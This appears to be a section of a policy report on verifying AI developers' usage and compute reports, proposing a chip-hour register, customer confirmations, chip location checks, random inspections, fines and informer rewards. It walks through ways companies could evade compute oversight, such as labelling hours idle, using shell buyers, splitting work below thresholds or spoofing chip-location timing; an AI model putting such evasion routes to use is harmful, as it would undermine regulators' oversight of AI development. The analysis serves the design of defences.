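The developer's report for each contract could match the provider's in all ten cases without revealing the total. The regulator would have to add up the reports from every provider, as the DEA could have done with opioid shipments to a single pharmacy. If the developer rented through a different subsidiary each time, the sum would be right only if every provider had identified the same parent company.

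## Who could check reports of model usage and internal use?

A developer's business customers and the cloud providers that resell its models could check much of its paid usage. Free use, use of open-weight models and the developer's own internal use are much harder to check. Usage is the last link in the chain, like the tailor's sale to a consumer. Even a complete count of chips and hours doesn't show what the models did or for whom.

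### What developers disclose

Developers mostly publish numbers of users, numbers of tokens and revenue, and they define each in their own way.

Google counts users by the month and OpenAI by the week. Google reported 950 million monthly users of its Gemini app on 22 July 2026 and more than a billion on 11 August, the second time without an exact figure, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says Its Gemini App Passed One Billion Monthly Users*. ChatGPT had close to a billion weekly users in late July, according to internal OpenAI data reported in Hess (2026), *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users*. A billion weekly users is harder to reach than a billion monthly users. If a billion people each opened an app on one random day a month, it would have a billion monthly users but only about 230 million in a given week.

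Token counts are closer to computation. Google's API, which lets other companies' software use its models, handled nearly 32 billion tokens a minute in October, up 40% in three months (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). That is about 1.4 quadrillion a month, presumably excluding use of the app. Gemini 4 Neon, a new model, passed 100 trillion API tokens within three weeks of its launch. But EconoTimes' *Google Says Gemini 4 Neon Processed 100 Trillion API Tokens* points out that this total doesn't show revenue, because prices differ for text sent, text generated and text reused from a cache.

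Revenue doesn't show usage very well either. Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 from metered use and subscriptions (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*), and a subscriber may pay the same fee for one question as for hundreds. Based on the figures in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute also rose from about 70 cents in the last quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Using the earlier ratio to estimate compute spending from second-quarter revenue would have given a figure about three times too high.

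Companies count the same kind of sale differently. If a customer pays $100 for a model through a cloud provider, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense. For some of these sales, OpenAI records only its own share as revenue. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) quotes an accounting professor who considers both approaches defensible.

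*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers give governments usage statistics and describe the fields in which people use their models. A regulator would have to define what is being counted before comparing those statistics with anyone else's. It should also expect developers to prefer a lower figure than the one they show investors, because EU law puts extra duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

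### Matching an AI bill with a company's own logs

Large business customers could provide the best second report. Anthropic had 11,900 customers that each paid it more than $100,000 a year, up from 950 in September 2025, according to Tully. Many customers that spend this much keep their own records of their usage.

Acharya (2026), in *The Two-Ledger Model*, describes how such a company could compare those records with its bills. It sends its employees' and software agents' requests through a gateway, a program that logs the model and the number of tokens for each request. At the end of the month it calculates:

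Unexplained amount = amount billed − logged use at the agreed prices

In Acharya's invented example, 7.4% of one provider's bill is unexplained at first. Price changes account for 1.1 percentage points, requests near the end of the month for 0.8 and idle reserved capacity for 1.5. The other 4.0 points come from a team that bypassed the gateway and paid for a model with a company card.

Acharya tested the method on about 110,000 simulated requests. He hid unlogged use worth up to 6.6% of the bill, and the method estimated it to within 0.24 percentage points. It also detected a 3% overcharge on one model and a shortfall where the provider had left 2% of another model's usage off the bill. These are good results, but Acharya chose the error rates himself and hasn't yet tried the method in a real company.

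Under-reporting matters most to a regulator. To understate its usage, a developer has to leave out some customers' tokens, which would still appear in those customers' logs. But a customer has little reason to complain about a bill that is too low. If the bill is right and only the developer's report to the regulator is wrong, the customer never sees the error. The regulator would therefore have to collect the customers' figures itself.

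Customers gain nothing by reporting their AI usage, and they may not want competitors to learn how much they use. Reporting should at least become easier with version 1.5 of FOCUS, a common format for cloud bills. That version was due in December 2026 and should show the model, the tokens and the person or agent that used them.

### Other companies that see some of the usage

| Possible reporter | What it sees | What it misses | Reason to report |
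|---|---|---|---|
| Business customer | Its own tokens, payments and purposes | Other customers; staff who bypass its logs | None, beyond keeping an invoice |
| Cloud that resells the model | Its customers' tokens and payments | The developer's direct sales | It has to account to the developer |
| App store | Downloads and subscriptions bought in the app | Use on the web; how much subscribers use | It counts sales for its commission, but not use |
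| Payment processor | Who paid, when and how much | Tokens and free users | US law already makes it report card receipts, to the IRS |
| Audience measurement firm | Estimated visitors and time spent | Automated access; use inside other products | It sells the estimates, so it wants people to trust them |

The resellers are the most useful of these after the business customers. Anthropic already has reason to check the sales that resellers report to it, so a regulator could ask for the statements that the companies use to pay each other. The regulator would have to allow for the cloud companies' cut. Axios reports that excluding this cut would lower Anthropic's total revenue by 6% to 10%. Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic, so these statements deserve the same caution as their reports of cloud hours.

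Payment data can show a trend without confirming a total. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reports that Ramp, which provides company cards and expense software, found that Anthropic overtook OpenAI in business customers in April 2026. Ramp's data cover only the companies that use its services, and its customer count gives a company that pays for one subscription the same weight as one that spends millions.

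### Free users and open-weight models

Free users make no payments that a bank, app store or tax office could record. The rewards some governments offer shoppers for collecting receipts wouldn't work here because free users don't get receipts, and paying people to report their use would encourage false reports. The main evidence is the developer's own account records, in which one person with three accounts can appear as three users.

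Advertising on a free chatbot could create a second party able to partly check its audience. An advertiser that pays for each view has reason to check that real people saw the advertisement, though this would not show how many tokens users consumed. Anthropic's filing shows no advertising business, so this check is not available for Anthropic.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone can run it on their own machines. The developer may know how often people downloaded the files, but one download could end up on a hobbyist's computer or in a service with millions of users. If a law required reports of total usage, the developer could only guess, so the duty to report would have to fall on whoever runs the model.

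Cross-verification works reasonably well for a company that sells access to an open-weight model, because it has customers, bills and usually a cloud provider. It works much less well for a company that runs the model on its own servers for its own staff, and hardly at all for a person who runs it on a laptop. A large amount of compute is outside the leading labs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half. But not all of the rest is open-weight usage, because it also runs other systems, such as search engines and advertising.

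### What the supply of compute can limit

Compute records can show that a usage figure is too high to be true. At two operations per parameter, a model that uses 200 billion parameters per token needs about 4 × 10^11 operations for each token. Running at full 16-bit speed, the 10,000 accelerators from the first example could perform 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP in a month, enough for:

2.6 × 10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^11) ≈ 65 trillion tokens

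With 8-bit numbers, the limit is about 130 trillion tokens. A developer that claimed to have processed 200 trillion tokens on these chips would be wrong, unless it had counted a lot of cached text, which takes far less computation. But if it had processed 10 trillion and reported 5 trillion, the calculation would not detect the underreporting. The regulator also needs to know the model's size, which developers often keep secret.

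| Claim | What compute records can show | Who could check it better |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens processed | An upper limit, if the model's size is known | Customers and resellers, for paid use |
| Compute used for internal research | An upper limit, after subtracting other confirmed uses | Evaluators with access to the logs |
| Number of users | Almost nothing | Audience measurement firms, roughly |
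| Revenue | Almost nothing | Customers, resellers and payment processors |
| Purpose of use | Nothing | The user, or someone who reads the conversations |

Purpose is the hardest thing to check because the same number of tokens and hours could help a student or a criminal. A business customer knows whether it used a model to process insurance claims or write software, but Acharya notes that the provider never sees which transaction a request belongs to. The provider may be able to guess the purpose from the request's text, if allowed to read it. The customer could report the purpose, but the regulator would have no independent report to compare it with.

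An upper limit on the usage a developer can claim is more valuable if the law treats research differently from serving customers. The think tank IFP proposes thresholds for AI systems that automate AI research, beyond which governments would encourage companies to move resources elsewhere, for example into serving customers and developing new applications. A developer could then gain by reporting research as serving customers. Customers' bills would limit how much paid service it could claim, but they couldn't expose an inflated figure for free use. Ecuadorian companies exploited a similar gap by adding their extra costs under a heading that officials couldn't easily check.

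### AI at work inside the developer

When a developer's own staff or AI agents use its models, the developer is both buyer and seller, so there is no outside customer whose report could be compared with its own. Companies that own their data centres have the same problem with chip-hours, but for internal model use the problem affects every developer, including those that rent all their compute.

What outsiders know about internal use comes almost entirely from the companies:

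- OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that its heaviest internal user consumes about 100 billion tokens a month, according to TechNews' *奧特曼曝 OpenAI 內部 token 用量冠軍，每月消耗 1,000 億 token* (2026).
- Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges into its production software, according to GRC Report's *Anthropic's Latest Findings Point to a Growing Governance Challenge Inside AI Development*.
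- Anthropic estimated that AI-driven research took about 12% of its AI research and development compute between 13 and 20 July 2026, and safety work about 6% (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*).

The third figure is the most useful because it measures a share of compute, but the total depends on what counts as AI-driven research. If an AI agent uses 1,000 chip-hours to plan an experiment and 50,000 to run it, the total could be 1,000 or 51,000 chip-hours.

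Suppliers could confirm Anthropic's total spending on compute, which was $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026. Their bills would not show how much of it went to research or how much of that research was AI-driven. Most of the spending went to research and development, and an estimated share of less than a third went to serving customers, according to Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. If the July week was typical and both documents define research compute in the same way, AI-driven research cost more than $500 million in those six months.

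Total compute is also too coarse to reveal much about individual projects. OpenAI's heaviest user would need about 4 × 10^22 FLOP a month on a model that uses 200 billion parameters per token. At 40% utilisation, 39 accelerators could supply that, out of a fleet equivalent to 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025. A thousand such users would take up only about 2% of the fleet.

Employees could expose false figures, especially if the law rewarded whistleblowers. But an engineer usually knows what one team does, not what share of the company's compute goes to AI-driven research. If AI agents take over more of the research, fewer people will know enough to recognize a false figure and report it.

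Outside evaluators could look at the logs directly. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes Anthropic's plan to embed evaluators from several independent organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. They would check safety practices, report incidents and monitor measures such as the division of compute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's filing as a commitment to do this even if other labs don't, but to take other steps to slow AI development only if the whole industry does. The arrangement is voluntary, so Anthropic could presumably end it. The SAFE AI Act would give government evaluators a similar position by law.

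An evaluator could check a random sample of 300 chip-hours, instead of reading every log, to see whether each label matched what the chip was doing. If it found no false labels, it could be 95% confident that false labels covered less than about 1% of the logged hours. It could also compare the logs with the supplier's bill to check that they were complete, since a developer could hide a job by deleting its record. Even then, the false labels it missed could cover a lot of compute, because 1% of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 was equivalent to about 17,000 H100s.

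## What rules would make each party report the other correctly?

At present, a cloud provider loses nothing when a developer reports too few compute hours. The two would have opposed interests if the provider were held responsible for every hour that no customer had accepted, including the legal duties attached to it. The provider would then want its customers to report every hour they used.

The hypothetical scheme below applies this idea to the whole chain. No government seems to have proposed it, though researchers have proposed many of its parts separately.

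1. A register lists every accelerator and its current holder, starting with the chip's designer. A chip stays on the seller's account until a named buyer confirms receipt.
2. Each quarter, the owner of a data centre must account for every hour its chips could have run.
3. An hour leaves the owner's account when a named customer confirms having received it. The customer must then say what it did with the hour, and the hour counts towards any threshold that applies to the customer.
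4. The owner can also show from its job logs that it used the hour itself, or from power readings that the chip was idle or under repair.
5. Any hour left over counts as the owner's own training compute, and the owner pays a charge for it.

Under VAT, a buyer needs the seller's invoice to claim its credit. Here the seller needs the buyer's confirmation to clear its account.

### One quarter's accounts

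Suppose a provider has 100,000 accelerators, which could supply 216 million hours in 90 days.

| Use | Hours, millions | Who answers for them | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold | 150 | Customers | Their confirmations |
| Provider's own use | 30 | Provider | Job logs |
| Idle or under repair | 20 | Provider | Power readings, repair records |
| Unexplained | 16 | Provider, as if it had trained a model | None |

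The provider is responsible for the 16 million hours even if it doesn't know how they were used. At 40% utilisation, they could have supplied 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, more than twice the EU's threshold, so the provider would have to notify the regulator of a training run or show that there wasn't one.

The company would get, say, 30 days to investigate. It might find that a reseller forgot to confirm 9 million hours and that its own engineers used another 5 million to test new machines. It would then owe the charge on the remaining 2 million.

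Suppose one customer is billed for 60 million hours but confirms only 52 million. The other 8 million return to the provider's account, raising its unexplained total from 16 million to 24 million. This gives the provider a reason to contest the customer's figure, using the invoice, the payment and its allocation logs. If the regulator accepts this evidence, the customer becomes responsible for the 8 million hours and the charge on them.

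Customers should confirm the hours billed, not just those they used, or every unused reservation would start a dispute.

### How large the charge has to be

The duties alone wouldn't always create opposed interests. When the cloth factory hid its purchase of cotton, it lost a credit of 20 and the farmer saved a tax of 20. But compute duties can be worth very different amounts to the two sides. A developer just below a threshold might save millions by shifting 8 million hours to its provider, while the extra hours would make little difference to a provider already far above the threshold.

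The charge has to make up the difference. Suppose the 8 million hours were a training run that went slightly over the threshold, and that hiding it is worth $50 million to the developer and provider together. If the hours remain unexplained, the pair gain nothing once the charge reaches:

$50 million ÷ 8 million hours = $6.25 an hour

That is two and a half times the $2.50 an hour the example developer pays to rent its chips. A provider that honestly lost track of 2 million hours would owe $12.5 million, so the scheme would be harsh on poor record-keeping. A provider that could explain all its hours would owe nothing.

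The charge can be this low compared with the fines discussed below because the provider can't avoid it by saying nothing. With VAT, a sale that neither firm reports is missing from the records. Here the hours come from the chip count, so they remain on the provider's account until someone accepts them.

### Joint omission

A provider and a developer that want to hide 8 million hours must therefore report them under another heading, much as Ecuadorian companies reported false costs when they could no longer hide revenue.

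They could call the hours idle time. Eight million hours is about 3,700 accelerators running all quarter. At 1.25 kilowatts each, they would draw around 4.6 megawatts, less than 4% of what all 100,000 would use at full load. The site's electricity bill probably wouldn't be enough to tell whether those chips were idle, especially since idle chips also draw some power. The regulator would need rack-level readings from meters the provider couldn't alter.

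The provider could instead add the hours to its own 30 million, so that 8 million of the 38 million hours would carry a false label. An evaluator who checked 20 of the 38 million at random would have a 99% chance of picking at least one false entry, but would still have to recognise it. The check gets much weaker if the provider can mix the false hours into a larger total. In a fleet supplying 3.8 billion hours, all reported as own use, 20 random checks would have about a 4% chance of picking at least one false entry. This is another reason to require separate accounts for each cluster.

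### A shell company as the buyer

A shell buyer is a more serious threat because, like a ghost firm that declares its false sales, it leaves no mismatch to find. The provider names a newly formed company as the customer for its 16 million unexplained hours, and that company confirms them. The company then reports some harmless use, or disappears before it has to report any use.

Identity checks would stop the crudest attempts at evasion. Egan and Heim (2023) proposed in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that cloud providers verify large customers, keep records and report customers that match a high-risk profile. Avellar and Grunewald would have chip exporters, in high-risk cases, collect the names of the buyer's parent companies, owners and directors, the intended use and the address of the machines, and screen them against government lists.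 They warn that screening software can miss a concealed owner if its data are out of date.

The regulator could also require a new customer to leave a deposit before its confirmations counted. At $6.25 an hour, a deposit for 16 million hours would be $100 million. This resembles the credit limit that Sint Nicolaas and Jafari propose for VAT and has the same weakness, since an honest company that suddenly grows may not have the money. The regulator could reduce the deposit for customers that had reported reliably for a year or two.

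If a customer vanishes anyway, its hours should count as the provider's again. As with India's VAT credits, a company that did nothing wrong could bear the loss. Strict liability still seems reasonable for large sales, because a provider selling 16 million hours, worth $40 million at the example price, can afford to find out who the buyer is. For small sales, it would be fairer to release a provider from liability if it had carried out the required checks. Otherwise, providers might refuse to deal with young companies.

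### Chips outside the register

Matching reported hours can't reveal an unregistered chip, because nobody has to account for its time. A few thousand such chips could complete a training run at the EU threshold in three months.

The scheme makes it harder to divert registered chips. If each server held eight chips, the Southeast Asian company that allegedly replaced 2,107 Super Micro servers with replicas would have had to explain about 36 million chip-hours every quarter. It could have invented customers or claimed that the machines were idle. Otherwise, at $6.25 an hour, it would have owed about $228 million a quarter. If the company had disappeared, the chips would have returned to Super Micro's account, so Super Micro would have had a strong reason to check on them more than once.

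A holder could also falsely report that chips had broken and send them elsewhere. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 NVIDIA chips in which operators replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, a fleet of 100,000 would lose 450 chips a year, so a write-off of 3,000 would look suspicious. But the study's rate is based on only about five replacements a year, and honest operators of other data centres may have much higher rates. A better rule would keep a chip reported broken on its holder's account until an inspector or the manufacturer had received it.

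This wouldn't help with chips that another country designs and makes itself, or with those sold before the register opened. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes finding existing chips through sales records, power consumption, intelligence work and whistleblowers. It would also ban holding more than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside monitored sites. Such a low limit would make hidden clusters easier to recognise, but would bring many ordinary companies and university departments under inspection.

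### Building the register

A register could start with much less reporting than the scheme needs. Grunewald and Fist propose that anyone who initiates a transfer of more than 100 controlled chips involving a foreign owner or location notify the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) within a month. They think BIS could do this under its existing powers and budget. They expect the cost to companies to be small, because large sellers already track the information and small distributors make few enough sales to report them by hand.

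A smuggler could stay below that limit by ordering 100 chips at a time, and a sale between two US companies with data centres in the US wouldn't count. The month's delay is also a problem, since a server can reach China in days. A better rule would have the buyer confirm receipt when the shipment arrives, with no minimum quantity for companies that already hold many chips.

Avellar and Grunewald describe software that could check the register for gaps. In their version, exporters upload reports on their customers, and the software compares these with export licences, shipping records and serial numbers. It flags any large customer without a report, any duplicate report and any report filed for the wrong site. Officials then decide which cases to pursue. The same software could flag a chip with two holders, or a customer that resold more hours than it had confirmed buying.

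These checks work because the software starts from the shipping records, so an exporter can't avoid notice by failing to report a customer. But every document may describe the same false sale, so the register also needs evidence from the chips.

### Asking the chip where it is

An advanced AI chip can hold a secret cryptographic key, which lets it prove its identity to another computer. To check the chip's location, a trusted server sends it a challenge and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at roughly 200 kilometres per millisecond. The signal has to go there and back, so a chip that replies within 4 milliseconds is no more than about 400 kilometres from the server.

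Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip's software would cost less than $1 million to develop and the servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Engineers have built a basic version for the H100, and NVIDIA is developing its own, reportedly starting with its newer Blackwell chips. The replicas in the Super Micro case would presumably have failed such a test, since they didn't work at all.

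An operator can mislead the server by delaying replies to hide where a chip is, or by using unusually fast private connections to make it seem closer than it is. An intruder who controlled the trusted server could falsify the timing. Chips can't reply while they are boxed, so the method can't track them between the factory and the data centre. It also doesn't show who is using a chip or what for. It can support the first two steps of the scheme by confirming that chips exist and are roughly where their holder says, but it can't confirm reports of how their hours were used.

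A missing reply should count against the holder. According to Grunewald and Fist, the version of the Chip Security Act introduced in May 2025 took this approach by requiring exporters to tell BIS if a chip stopped confirming that it was outside the countries of concern. The House committee's later version doesn't require such signals. On 3 December 2026, the Senate Banking Committee's chairman, Tim Scott, signalled his support for adding the chip bills to the annual defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026).

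### Inspection without warning

Rehman would replace the Chip Security Act's "periodic" inspections with inspections that are random or at very short notice. Inspectors could check a random sample instead of every chip. As with the sample of chip-hours, if 1% of chips are missing, a sample of about 300 has a 95% chance of including a missing one. If 5% are missing, 60 are enough. These sample sizes are almost the same for fleets of 10,000 and 100,000 chips, so random inspection takes relatively little work at large sites.

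The inspector may not have to travel. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS choose serial numbers from the register and ask the holder to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. A chip diverted to Shanghai would be hard to get to the embassy in Kuala Lumpur in time. BIS could lend replacements to limit the disruption. Embassy staff would need secure storage and enough training to recognise a replica or a switched serial number, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

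Live video is another option, but an operator could now generate a convincing false feed. Avellar and Grunewald would have inspectors give unexpected instructions during the call, such as opening a particular rack. They rate video inspection below returning chips or visiting the site.

None of these inspections would reveal that a buyer is a shell company. They show that a provider has its 100,000 chips, but not who used them. To identify the real user, inspectors need billing records, logs and people willing to talk.

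### Fines and informers

The penalty for filing a false confirmation or inventing a job must be larger than the hourly charge. If two companies gained $50 million by hiding a run, a $1 million fine would leave them with $49 million, even if the regulator always caught them. The fine needed to deter them is their joint gain divided by the chance of detection, so it falls quickly as detection improves.

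| Chance of detection | Fine needed to cancel a $50 million gain |
|---|---|
| 5% | $1 billion |
| 18% | $275 million |
| 64% | $78 million |
| 100% | $50 million |

In 2023, BIS fined the disk-drive maker Seagate $300 million for sales to the Chinese company Huawei, as Grunewald and Fist note. A fine of that size would deter the pair if they thought their chance of being caught was above 17%. Export penalties have risen since, and pending legislation could raise them further, according to *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties*, from the think tank CSIS. But those penalties are for breaking export rules, so a compute law would need its own.

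Rewarding informers is probably the cheapest way to raise the chance of catching lies that software can't find. If 20 employees know that a job's label is false and each has a 1% chance of informing, the regulator has an 18% chance of hearing about it, as in the example of employers and their staff. If a reward raises each employee's chance to 5%, the regulator's chance rises to 64%, and the fine needed to deter the lie falls from $275 million to $78 million. Nobody knows how much a reward would change those chances in an AI company, where many employees own shares that a scandal could make worthless.

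Grunewald and Fist recommend paying informers 10% to 30% of the penalty, as the US securities regulator does. That regulator has paid more than $2.2 billion to 444 people, an average of about $5 million. A bill introduced in the Senate in April 2025 would create a similar programme for export violations. The reward also depends on the size of the fine. An informer would get $100,000 to $300,000 from a $1 million fine, which is too little to make up for losing a career at a leading AI company. The same share of a $300 million fine would be $30 million to $90 million.

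Grunewald and Fist would also let private individuals sue violators on the government's behalf and keep part of the penalty. In fiscal year 2022, such lawsuits brought in about 90% of the $2.2 billion the US recovered under its main law against defrauding the government. To limit trivial claims, they suggest rewards only for violations worth at least $1 million.

Fines also work only if the offender can pay. A shell company can't, and a small provider might go bankrupt. Deposits solve this because the regulator already has the money. Pakistan's tax authority similarly did better by refusing false credits than by chasing unpaid tax. But a company shouldn't lose its deposit automatically when two reports disagree, since most mismatches in other reporting systems have innocent causes. The regulator could freeze an amount equal to the charge on the disputed hours and release it once the companies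 have explained the mismatch.

Revoking a provider's licence would be a stronger threat, but not always a believable one, because few officials would shut down a data centre that hospitals and banks also use. The regulator could more plausibly stop the provider from receiving new chips, or order it to cut off one customer. Egan and Heim point out that a provider can suspend cloud access at any time, whereas an exporter can't take back a chip it has shipped.

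### The regulator's workload

At its present size, BIS would struggle to run the scheme. Grunewald and Fist reported in June 2025 that its budget was $191 million, with only around $55 million for export enforcement. As of May 2024, it reportedly had two in-house Mandarin speakers. The Trump administration has asked for $450 million for the 2027 fiscal year, but Avellar and Grunewald think even that wouldn't fully meet the agency's needs, partly because its technology is outdated.

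False alarms would take up much of the staff's time. Suppose the regulator receives 1,000 pairs of reports each quarter, 20% of them disagree, and each disagreement takes an official ten working days to resolve. With 60 working days in a quarter, the regulator would need about 33 people. If 79% of the pairs disagreed, as in Uganda's VAT records, it would need about 130. If five of the 200 disagreements at the 20% rate involved deliberate lies, the other 195 investigations would mostly uncover clerical errors.

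A tolerance for small gaps would cut this workload. A run at the EU threshold takes at least 1.4 million hours on H100s, so the regulator could leave smaller gaps for the companies to resolve. It would have to add up each developer's gaps across providers and quarters, or a developer could hide a large run by spreading it over several small gaps. The limit would have to be lower for faster chips, which finish the same run in fewer hours.

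Companies should also get a chance to correct mistakes before anyone treats them as suspects. Help with filing would prevent some errors, but CSIS notes that government training and outreach on export rules have slowed while penalties have risen. The same pattern would harm a new reporting system.

Private auditors could do some of the verification. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS accredit them, but no accreditation system exists yet. An auditor paid by the company it inspects would face some of the same temptation as a cloud provider reporting on its best customer. The regulator could reduce this problem by choosing the auditor and billing the company.

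Grunewald and Fist argue that extra enforcement would pay for itself, since penalties for smuggling 2,100 H100s a year would cover the 64% increase in BIS's budget that the White House requested for 2026. But the fines go to the federal government as a whole, so BIS would still depend on Congress to pay its staff.

### The case against central records

A complete record of who holds and rents AI chips would be valuable to competitors, foreign spies and governments that wanted to control AI companies. A rival could see when a developer had started an unusually large training run, and a hostile state could learn where the chips were.

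The information could also become public without a theft. On 19 November 2026, Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used powers under the Export Control Reform Act to publish information from applications to sell NVIDIA's and AMD's AI chips in China, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026). Publishing it may have been justified, but the case shows that BIS alone doesn't control who sees what companies file.

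Officials could also misuse the records, for example to find and cut off a developer that had displeased them. *An International Agreement* accepts that tracking and restricting compute creates some risk of authoritarianism and could leak sensitive information, although it judges the present course more dangerous. Heim and colleagues warn that closer oversight may also make it harder for US providers to sell abroad, especially to foreign governments.

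The records might also be less useful than they seem. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that some of the most worrying uses of AI, such as weapons development, may not need exceptional amounts of compute. Better algorithms also let developers build equally capable models with less compute. Focusing on declared sites can also miss secret activity. In the 1980s, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) concentrated on inspecting declared nuclear facilities, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme. It has since drawn on a much wider range of information about each country.

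These objections are strongest against a permanent database of every customer and contract, and weaker if a few dozen large companies report quarterly totals, keep the detailed records themselves, and hand those over only when hours remain unexplained. But then the regulator wouldn't routinely see customers' names, so a shell company could go unnoticed for longer.

### Matching figures without reading them

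Encryption could allow closer checking without a central list of contracts. In the VAT system that Sint Nicolaas and Jafari propose, firms record transactions as "commitments". A commitment hides a number and stops the sender from changing it later, but a computer can still add several hidden numbers together without revealing them.

For compute, a provider and its customer could submit a sealed transfer of 60 million hours, with a mathematical proof that the provider's account falls by exactly as much as the customer's rises. The regulator could check the proof without learning the figure. At the end of the quarter, each company would reveal only its balance. The regulator would see that the example provider has 66 million hours left to account for, but not how it divided the other 150 million among its customers.

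The regulator would also see each developer's total across all its providers, which it needs to apply a compute threshold. This total would expose a developer that had split its work among ten clouds, provided it used the same identity with each. But the total is itself a trade secret, so companies would still have to reveal some confidential information, though less than without encryption.

In Sint Nicolaas and Jafari's design, the buyer starts each transfer, because only the buyer always knows who the other party is. Both companies' computers must then take part, and each company must keep its secret keys safe. Ordinary bookkeeping software could manage this, and large cloud companies should find it easy. A company can also prove whether it dealt with a particular fraudulent firm, which would help the regulator trace the suppliers of a customer that had vanished.

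Two companies can still seal the same false number, because the proof shows only that their accounts agree. It doesn't show that the customer exists or told the truth about its work.

### Small customers

Most cloud customers should be exempt from reporting. Egan and Heim recommend a threshold that covers developers of the most advanced models and exempts everyone else, with regular reviews as training becomes more efficient. With a threshold of 1 million accelerator-hours a quarter, only a customer running more than about 460 accelerators continuously would have to confirm its hours. A start-up running 64 continuously would use about 138,000 hours and wouldn't have to file anything.

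The provider would report all its exempt customers as one total, which creates a gap like the one for consumer sales in Uganda. A dishonest provider could account for 16 million hours with only about 116 invented start-ups of that size. If the total rose suddenly, the regulator could ask for the list of exempt customers and contact a random sample of them. If all the growth came from invented companies, a handful of calls would probably be enough to expose the fraud.

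A real developer could also stay below the threshold at each provider. It could use 900,000 hours at each of ten providers in a quarter, for a total of 9 million, which is more than a training run at the EU threshold needs at 40% utilisation. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that cloud providers share information about such customers, as banks do to detect fraud. Egan and Heim propose that the government first explain how far competition law allows this, because the providers are rivals.

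### Customers abroad

A US regulator can't make a foreign company confirm the hours it bought. If the customer's government doesn't share reports, the scheme could leave those hours on the US provider's account. Deducting them without confirmation would create the kind of gap at the border that missing traders exploit in VAT.

The provider would then have to bear the duties itself or persuade the customer to submit to US reporting. Some customers would go to a foreign provider instead. The scheme would therefore need several countries to join. They could accept each other's confirmations, so a sale between two of them would clear the account as a domestic sale does.

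The US has some influence over countries that stay out, because many foreign data centres depend on US-designed chips. Foreign resellers are already liable under US export law, but tracing chips through their books usually requires help from their own governments. In its November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face consequences including import restrictions, new licence requirements and temporary export bans on the companies involved. It could use similar pressure to obtain reports. Such threats would matter a great deal to Malaysia, but much less to a country that could make enough AI chips of its own.
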